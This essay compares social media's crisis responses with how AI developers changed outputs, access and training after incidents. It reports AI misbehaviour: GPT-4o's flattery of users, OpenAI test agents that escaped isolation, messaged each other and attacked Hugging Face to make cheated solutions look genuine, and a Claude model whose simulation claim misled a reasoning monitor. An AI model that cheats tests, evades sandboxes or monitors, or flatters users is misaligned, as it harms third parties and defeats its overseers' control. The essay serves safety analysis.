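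In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell examined cases in which platforms had changed their recommendations to promote values such as well-being or accuracy. Platforms usually had people label examples, then trained a classifier on the labels. This worked for a variety of issues, but companies addressed them one at a time and seldom involved users. Stray and his colleagues looked to alignment research for ways to learn more complex values directly from the people affected.

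Other writers use social media as a warning about AI. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media*, listed five features that AI shares with social media: advertising, surveillance, the rapid spread of content, the difficulty of switching to a rival, and monopoly. They proposed regulation, antitrust enforcement and publicly built AI. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, drew on her time at TikTok to argue that adding safety after launch costs far more than designing it in. She also warned that laws written in a crisis had often been blunt.

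In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025), writing as members of Meta's Oversight Board, credit scandals with forcing platforms to take safety more seriously. They want AI companies to copy much of what followed, including detailed rules, complaints procedures and outside experts. A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team reaches a different conclusion in *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, arguing that platforms spent fifteen years asking whether a post should stay up when they should have asked what they wanted people to see. The essay warns that AI companies may repeat the error by spending too much on filters and too little on training.

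| Work | Social media's role | A crisis as a brief opening | New objectives preferred to filters | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendrov and Nixon | Testing ground for alignment | No | Yes | Research methods |
| Stray and colleagues | The problem to solve | No | Yes | Ways to learn users' values |
| Brookings | Example of misalignment | No | Yes | Broader objectives |
| Schneier and Sanders | Warning | No | No | Regulation |
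| Vykhrest | Warning | Partly | Partly | Safer product design |
| Carozza and Nossel | Model to improve on | Partly | No | Rules and appeals |
| *Speed-Running Content Moderation* | Warning | No | Yes | Better training |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | None | Yes | No | Treaties and emergency tools |
| *The Pre-Positioning Problem* | None | Yes | No | Policies and contacts |

None of these works makes the whole argument. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* comes closest, but it doesn't claim that a crisis determines what companies spend money on. The works on policy windows make a similar claim about laws and treaties, but a company's managers may not behave like a legislature.

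### Were better methods missing or unwelcome?

The history of social media fits the argument less well than it first appears. Facebook's funding for crisis response did not run out quickly, since the company still reported about 40,000 safety staff in late 2024. Its staff also proposed ranking fixes within a few years of the first crisis, but executives weakened or refused many of them, at least partly because they feared losing engagement. A lack of alternatives was therefore not the main obstacle.

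The emergency measures of 2020 are better evidence that preparation helps, because Facebook's staff already had the tools and could introduce the measures quickly. But the company soon withdrew most of them. A new training method would therefore have to be ready when a crisis came and cheap enough for companies to keep using afterwards.

Some people in AI safety think that having fixes ready is already a smaller problem than getting companies to use them. *Best practices already exist* points out that even the AI developer Anthropic scored only 35% in a 2024 rating of companies' risk management. It also quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who has "a list of 40 things, none of which seem that hard" that companies don't want to do. If companies ignore easy measures now, they might also leave a finished training method unused.

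*Reshaping the AI Industry* sharpens this doubt by asking whether the industry would adopt a method that solved the alignment problem but raised the computing power needed for training by 10%. For a training run that cost $1 billion, the method would add about $100 million, one-fiftieth of what Zuckerberg said Meta spent on safety in 2023. A large company could afford that, but its managers might still refuse if they expected the extra work to let a rival release its model first.

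This objection weakens the claim that preparation is enough, but it also gives researchers a more useful target. They can reduce the computing a method needs, test it on models of commercial size, and measure whether customers notice the difference. A manager in a crisis is more likely to accept a known cost of 2% than an unknown one. Vendrov and Nixon forecast that companies will adopt methods once they are practical and profitable, and this forecast also depends on such work.

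A crisis can also lead to funding for slow research. According to *Warning Shots*, Congress put billions of dollars into education within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957, and the annual budget of the National Science Foundation tripled by 1959. That money came from a government competing with a rival state, and the competition kept attention high for years. An AI company with its next release due in three months has less reason to wait for basic research.

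The crisis may also fail to create an opening for new policy. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the opening after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was too small for what safety groups tried to do with it. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he added that people may not recognize an early AI-assisted cyberattack or pandemic as an AI problem until public attention has moved on. This is a serious objection to a political strategy that only works after a disaster. It matters less for research on training, because a method that makes models more reliable is useful even if no crisis comes.

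Filters could shorten any policy window that exists. A window can close when people think the problem "has been seemingly fixed", according to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, which summarizes Kingdon. A company that announces a new filter a week after an incident may satisfy reporters and legislators even if the model's behaviour has not changed. But the staff Facebook hired to police posts also designed many of its ranking fixes, so money for filters can support people who later propose better fixes.

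### How an AI model differs from a feed

The most important difference is who suffers when the system fails. Brookings distinguished "direct" alignment, where an AI system does what its operator wants, from "social" alignment, where it benefits society at large. Twitter's feed seemed to have direct alignment, since it was very good at keeping people engaged, but its harms fell on users and the public. Ranking by engagement also earned the platforms money directly.

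Customers pay for AI assistants that do what they ask. If a coding assistant ignores instructions or deletes files it should have kept, its developer loses business to a rival. The developer therefore has a reason to train the model to follow instructions reliably, even without a scandal. Social media is a poor precedent for objective-level changes that, like this one, pay for themselves.

That incentive has limits. Customers reward work that looks right to them, so they may prefer a model that confidently reports success to one that admits it failed. A model can also harm people who aren't its customers. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, to collect data, and the agent gets it by breaking into another firm's server. The customer has the data it wanted, even though the other firm was harmed. The social media precedent is most relevant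 to cases like this, where market pressure alone may not lead the developer to change the training.

AI developers also have frequent opportunities to change how their models behave because, as *Preparing for a Warning Shot* notes, they often retrain and replace them. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe a plan to respond to signs of misalignment in a model by looking for the cause, rewinding the fine-tuning as far as necessary, and trying again. A company that already works this way doesn't need a separate project to change its training after an incident.

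But a feed was even easier to alter than a model, and Facebook still kept engagement as its main target for years. A developer that can retrain a model may also keep the same objective, adding examples of the latest failure and scoring everything else as before. If it repeats this until the model passes its tests, the model may still misbehave elsewhere. The plan on Anthropic's blog allows for this by including continued monitoring after release.

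The law gives AI developers another reason to act. A chatbot's developer supplies the answers itself, and Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely agree that Section 230 won't protect the developer as it has protected platforms. According to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a federal judge in a case over the death of a fourteen-year-old rejected the chatbot company Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment shielded its chatbot's responses, and the case settled in early 2026. The threat of damages makes doing nothing more expensive, but it doesn't necessarily favour better training, since a company may think a visible filter will impress a jury more.

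Consumer chatbots resemble social media feeds. Schneier and Sanders predicted that AI companies would face pressure to put advertising into conversations, where users would find it hard to tell a good recommendation from a paid one. Even without advertising, a company that counts daily users gains when people return more often. Training that relies on users' approval can also teach a model to flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. A developer that reduces flattery may find that people spend less time with its chatbot. Facebook faced the same conflict over posts that people disliked but kept opening the app to see.

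There is also no agreed objective to replace users' approval. In a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommendations wrote that he didn't know how to measure whether they were aligned with users' interests, so he couldn't tell whether he was making progress.

Vendrov and Nixon conceded in 2021 that their evidence of specific harms was weak. In the comments, one of them still thought that some changes, such as optimizing for what users endorse on reflection, would probably help even if feeds had caused no particular problem. A critic replied that a company might collect thousands of such judgments and train a model to predict them. If those examples cover too few situations, the model may give high scores to terrible content that the examples didn't include, such as posts encouraging suicide. Developers of AI assistants face the same risk when they train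 a model to predict which answers people will approve of.

The exchange supports testing a new objective well before a crisis, because a company that rushed it into use could replace a familiar problem with an unknown one.

### When a filter is the right response

Filters are a second-best fix in this argument, but they may be the best first response to misuse by outsiders. If criminals find wording that makes a model write malicious software, the developer can block such requests while it retrains the model. Retraining takes longer and may not stop someone who invents another wording. The Russian accounts on Facebook were a similar case of misuse, and removing them was reasonable.

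Some complaints also need a person to handle them. Carozza and Nossel want users to be able to object to false or defamatory answers, and to reach a human when the harm is severe. A better training objective would reduce such errors, but someone whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime needs a correction that day. Carozza and Nossel also want companies to bring in more human expertise during wars and disasters.

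Filters are less effective against a model that misbehaves by itself. An agent may take hundreds of steps that each look harmless, and the filter has to recognize their combined effect. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes another weakness. Social media teams often caught bad posts by watching how accounts reshared them, without reading them closely, but a conversation between one user and one chatbot has no resharing to watch. Language models partly make up for this because they can judge the meaning of a text far better than older classifiers could.

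The essay proposes that software that examines the request should mainly help the model understand the situation, training should build good judgment, and a check on the answer should catch rare failures. If the final check blocks a lot, something earlier has gone wrong. The essay's author works for a company that evaluates models' answers, which the essay treats mostly as part of training, while Carozza and Nossel help run an appeals body for moderation. Each side recommends the kind of work it does, but the proposals are compatible, because a developer could block dangerous requests this week and also change the training of its next model.

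### What would count for or against the argument

A filter added after outsiders misuse a model is weak evidence either way, because a sensible company would probably add one whatever its motives. Incidents in which the model's own trained behaviour caused the harm are a better test. Four outcomes would be informative:

- A developer adds filters and leaves the training of its next models unchanged, although no tested alternative existed. This is what the argument predicts.
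- A developer does the same although a tested and affordable training method was available. This supports the prediction but counts against the remedy, because readiness was not enough.
- A developer adopts a method that researchers had finished before the incident, and passes over promising ones that they had not. This would be the best evidence for preparing early.
- A developer invents, tests and keeps a new training objective within a few months of the incident. This would suggest that preparation matters less than the argument claims.

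Observers would also have to follow each change for a year or more. Facebook's emergency measures would have looked like a success in November 2020. A training change that a developer keeps after attention has faded, even though it reduces usage somewhat, would be strong evidence that AI companies are behaving differently from Facebook.

Companies can announce a filter within days of an incident, while a change in training may appear only in the technical report on a model released months later, if they disclose it at all. A count of announcements from the first few weeks will therefore include more filters than training changes, even at a company that is doing both.

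## What AI developers changed after incidents in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its chatbot, ChatGPT, because it flattered users. Four months later the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. These incidents are a test of the prediction that AI developers will respond to a crisis mainly with filters.

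The fixes are easier to compare when grouped by whether they act on outputs, access or training. Output fixes check, block or replace what a model produces. Access fixes limit who can use a model or what the model can reach. Training fixes change what a model learns from or how the developer scores its answers.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was too agreeable. It endorsed people's doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI added instructions to the hidden text that the model reads before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

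OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company scores answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

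A small change in the weights given to different signals can be enough to make flattery win, even if nobody intends it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for approval, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who rate them instead of giving better answers.

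OpenAI's checks before the release shared a weakness with Facebook's ranking tests. The model did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the trial. It later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised changes to both training and testing. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, much as YouTube had done with its recommendations. It also planned to refine its core training techniques to steer the model away from flattery. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and from then on problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when a user trial went well.

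The rollback went well beyond filtering because it reversed a change in what the model had learned to maximize. It was also unusually easy, since OpenAI had the previous version ready and a chatbot that flatters everyone is a worse product. Neither post gives the new weights or says that OpenAI stopped using the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training of later models changed.

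A harmless episode a year later suggests that the new release process did not catch every faulty reward. The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026) describes how several GPT-5 models came to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. A reward meant to strengthen ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit spread through the training data to later models. According to a blog post by Winsome Marketing, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it had released GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. OpenAI changed the reward without a scandal forcing it to, and the change cost it almost no revenue because few customers were paying for the goblin references.

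### Lawsuits over chatbots and teenage suicide

The lawsuit against Character.AI over a fourteen-year-old's suicide began in October 2024. In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who lived in California sued OpenAI over his death. When the suit began, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It later denied in court that it was responsible for his death.

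OpenAI first announced changes to access and outputs. A week after the California suit, it promised parental controls within a month in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It also planned to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and was testing this by late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told GPT-4o users who had reacted strongly to the change that the system switched models only temporarily and for individual messages, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

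Other measures depended on the user's age. OpenAI said in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that it was building software to predict whether a user was under 18 and would automatically give minors a more protected version of ChatGPT. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and barred minors from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both companies must first identify minors, as Meta must under its settlement with the states, and parental controls help only families that use them.

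These fixes resemble moderation, because they route risky conversations or young users away from a model without changing it. But OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT's default model and released the new version on 3 October 2025, less than six weeks after the California suit. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, had clinicians check its definitions and write ideal responses, and used this material in training and testing. More than 170 clinicians took part.

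OpenAI measured the results in three ways:

| Subject | Estimated change in bad answers in real use | Change in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Good answers in automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | −65% | −39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | −65% | −52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about −80% | −42% | 50% to 97% |

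A "bad" answer here is one that falls short of OpenAI's guides. The real-use figure for suicide does not isolate the effect of retraining, because OpenAI also introduced other safeguards during the period it covers.

The automated tests produced the most favourable results. On emotional reliance, they showed the share of bad answers falling from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, while clinicians found a drop of 42%. The comparisons used different older models, so the figures need not match. But software that grades answers by the same guides that shaped the training may also miss faults that a clinician would notice. Two clinicians grading the same answer agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

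OpenAI chose the test conversations and recruited the clinicians, who compared more than 1,800 answers. Their ratings are better evidence than the company's automated scores, but they are not an independent check on how ChatGPT behaves with a teenager in distress.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users the company claimed that month.

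The retraining was a targeted change to the model, comparable to demoting a post in a feed. To address emotional reliance, OpenAI taught ChatGPT to encourage people to spend time with others, which could reduce how much they use the product. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* called this a shift from the company's earlier push to make the chatbot more empathetic and human-like. But OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in only about 0.03% of messages, so the effect on usage is probably small. A change that made ChatGPT less habit-forming for everyone would be a harder test of whether OpenAI will accept lower usage.

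The lawsuit did not start the retraining, though it may have sped it up. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) states that when the company launched GPT-5, nearly three weeks before the California suit, it said it was working on better tests and stronger safety for users in distress. This fits the idea that the fixes a company finishes after a crisis are the ones already under way.

In a later update, OpenAI gave ChatGPT "safety summaries", which help it recognize risks that become clear only over time. In the company's own tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries, so OpenAI can keep them without making ordinary answers less appealing.

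### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

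OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find material that might show how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers it asked for, but they assumed the scoring software would also check how they had got them, so they tried to make a fraudulent solution look genuine. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the test did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

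No customer or criminal had told the agents to do this. OpenAI identified four patterns behind their behavior: cheating to earn rewards, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization, and adopting goals from one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

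OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. During one training run that contributed to the model most responsible, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI said this may have made the model more likely to behave similarly in the July test. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation.

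OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each kind of work resume under stricter isolation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI was also cautious because it suspected that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the highest risk level in its safety rules.

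OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, which is a substantial increase for a safety measure. Its decision shows that a developer will sometimes accept such an increase after an incident.

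These fixes would probably have helped. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that running the agents with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, when it knew what to look for.

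OpenAI also announced changes to training. It was building practice tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stay within their permissions during long jobs. It was also making wider use of scoring software that rewards a model for correctly reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Rewarding an agent for stopping can change what it learns. Suppose an impossible task is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. An agent that honestly gives up gets 0, while one that cheats successfully 2% of the time averages 0.02, so repeated training favours cheating. If honestly reporting that the task is impossible gets 0.5, cheating has to succeed more than half the time to score higher. But the software must reward only correct reports. If an agent could get 0.5 by calling any task impossible, it would score higher by giving up on every task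 it expected to solve less than half the time.

This is an objective-level change, and it can discourage forms of cheating that nobody has foreseen. The change is modest, since OpenAI still trains its agents mainly to complete tasks. The company said it was already incorporating many of these advances into its next generation of models, but did not say how much weight the new rewards have.

Some of the underlying problems will take longer to fix. "It's not something you can solve overnight," Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, said in NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

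Outside reviewers confirmed much of what the agents did but not whether OpenAI's remedies worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, not the earlier training incidents or its planned remedies. The two groups did not see OpenAI's own report before OpenAI published it. They did have unusual access, including more than a thousand complete transcripts, and they accepted no payment.

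The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for broader investigations, in which outsiders would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* is blunter, arguing that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. That may be unfair to the training work, but only an outside test of the retrained models could show whether OpenAI has fixed more than the behaviour it caught.

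OpenAI had followed a similar sequence with another unreleased model, built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using the model saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring, then restored limited access.

### Anthropic's flawed training tasks

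Anthropic began searching its own test records two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The search later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone undetected for about seven months. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, had already complained in a letter to the company that an April incident went undetected for about three months.

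Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, described new isolation, real-time monitoring and rules for outside testers. For several weeks, the company had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, each of which is a practice task together with the software that scores it. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting staff review.

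Anthropic named flawed training environments as a major source of misbehaviour. Training may reward cheating when a model can cheat on a task or cannot complete it any other way. The company had acted on this problem before any of the incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training for a model called Mythos Preview, after the model learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and restored those only after repairing them.

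These changes suggest that developers sometimes alter training without waiting for a public crisis. Such work has limits, though. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Claude Mythos 5 still uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during one of the tests.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see how they would affect its behaviour. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce more dangerous behaviour. But because it used a high concentration of bad tasks, it does not show how much the flaws in ordinary training contributed to the real incidents.

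Anthropic was later less certain about the cause. It found that Mythos 5 had disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet, but could not trace this tendency to a single root cause in training. The tendency was weaker in newer models, and adding training environments designed to teach better behaviour reduced it further. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so it is uncertain how they would behave in a real one.

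The assessment also found that one type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor. Anthropic's new live monitoring reliably caught such behaviour in tests. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks.

### Which responses resemble the social media precedent

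| Incident | Cause the developer named | Fixes to outputs | Fixes to access | Fixes to training | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | New rewards and other changes weakened the main reward | Temporary new instructions | None announced | Rollback; new use of user feedback promised | Of the flattery, not of its cause |
| Suicide lawsuits, from 2024 (OpenAI) | Safeguards less reliable in long conversations | Rerouting of sensitive messages | Parental controls; age prediction | Retraining in October 2025 | Ratings by clinicians whom OpenAI recruited |
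| Hugging Face, 2026 | Cheating that training reinforced; impossible tasks; missing safeguards | Wider monitoring | Stronger isolation | Two-week pause; rewards for stopping safely; new practice tasks | Of what the agents did, not of the fixes |
| Claude test incidents, 2026 | Open internet connection; biased reasoning and recklessness, perhaps partly from flawed training tasks | Live monitoring and blocking | Stronger isolation; rules for testers | Some environments paused and repaired | METR investigation agreed |

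OpenAI's response to the flattery case fits the social media precedent least, because the company changed the model itself, restoring the old one within days. Its response to the lawsuits fits best, because most of the announced changes either rerouted conversations or separated out young users, and the retraining covered a narrow set of subjects. After the Hugging Face attack, the quickest fixes were again isolation and monitoring, which also fits the precedent. But OpenAI also interrupted training and changed some of the rewards used in it, and Facebook seldom made changes of this kind that set its product back as much.

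These differences depend partly on who was harmed. Flattery annoyed OpenAI's customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems, and a model that learns to cheat is less useful to the company that trained it. False stories that people enjoyed sharing did not threaten Facebook in these ways. The suicide cases are closer to Facebook's situation, because the worst harm fell on users and their families, while long, intimate conversations could increase usage.

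In each case the developer could draw on work it had already begun. OpenAI had been studying emotional reliance before the flattery episode but had not made it part of its release tests. It had started working on mental health before the California lawsuit, and it said its training changes after the July attack sped up existing work. These cases support the advice to develop fixes early, although a company under criticism has a motive to say it was already working on the problem.

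The speed of the changes is weaker evidence against the social media precedent than it seems. OpenAI could retrain its models within weeks because it used familiar methods with new examples and rewards. Neither company has shown that it adopted a wholly new training objective after an incident. It is also too early to know whether the changes made after July 2026 will last once they start to delay a release.
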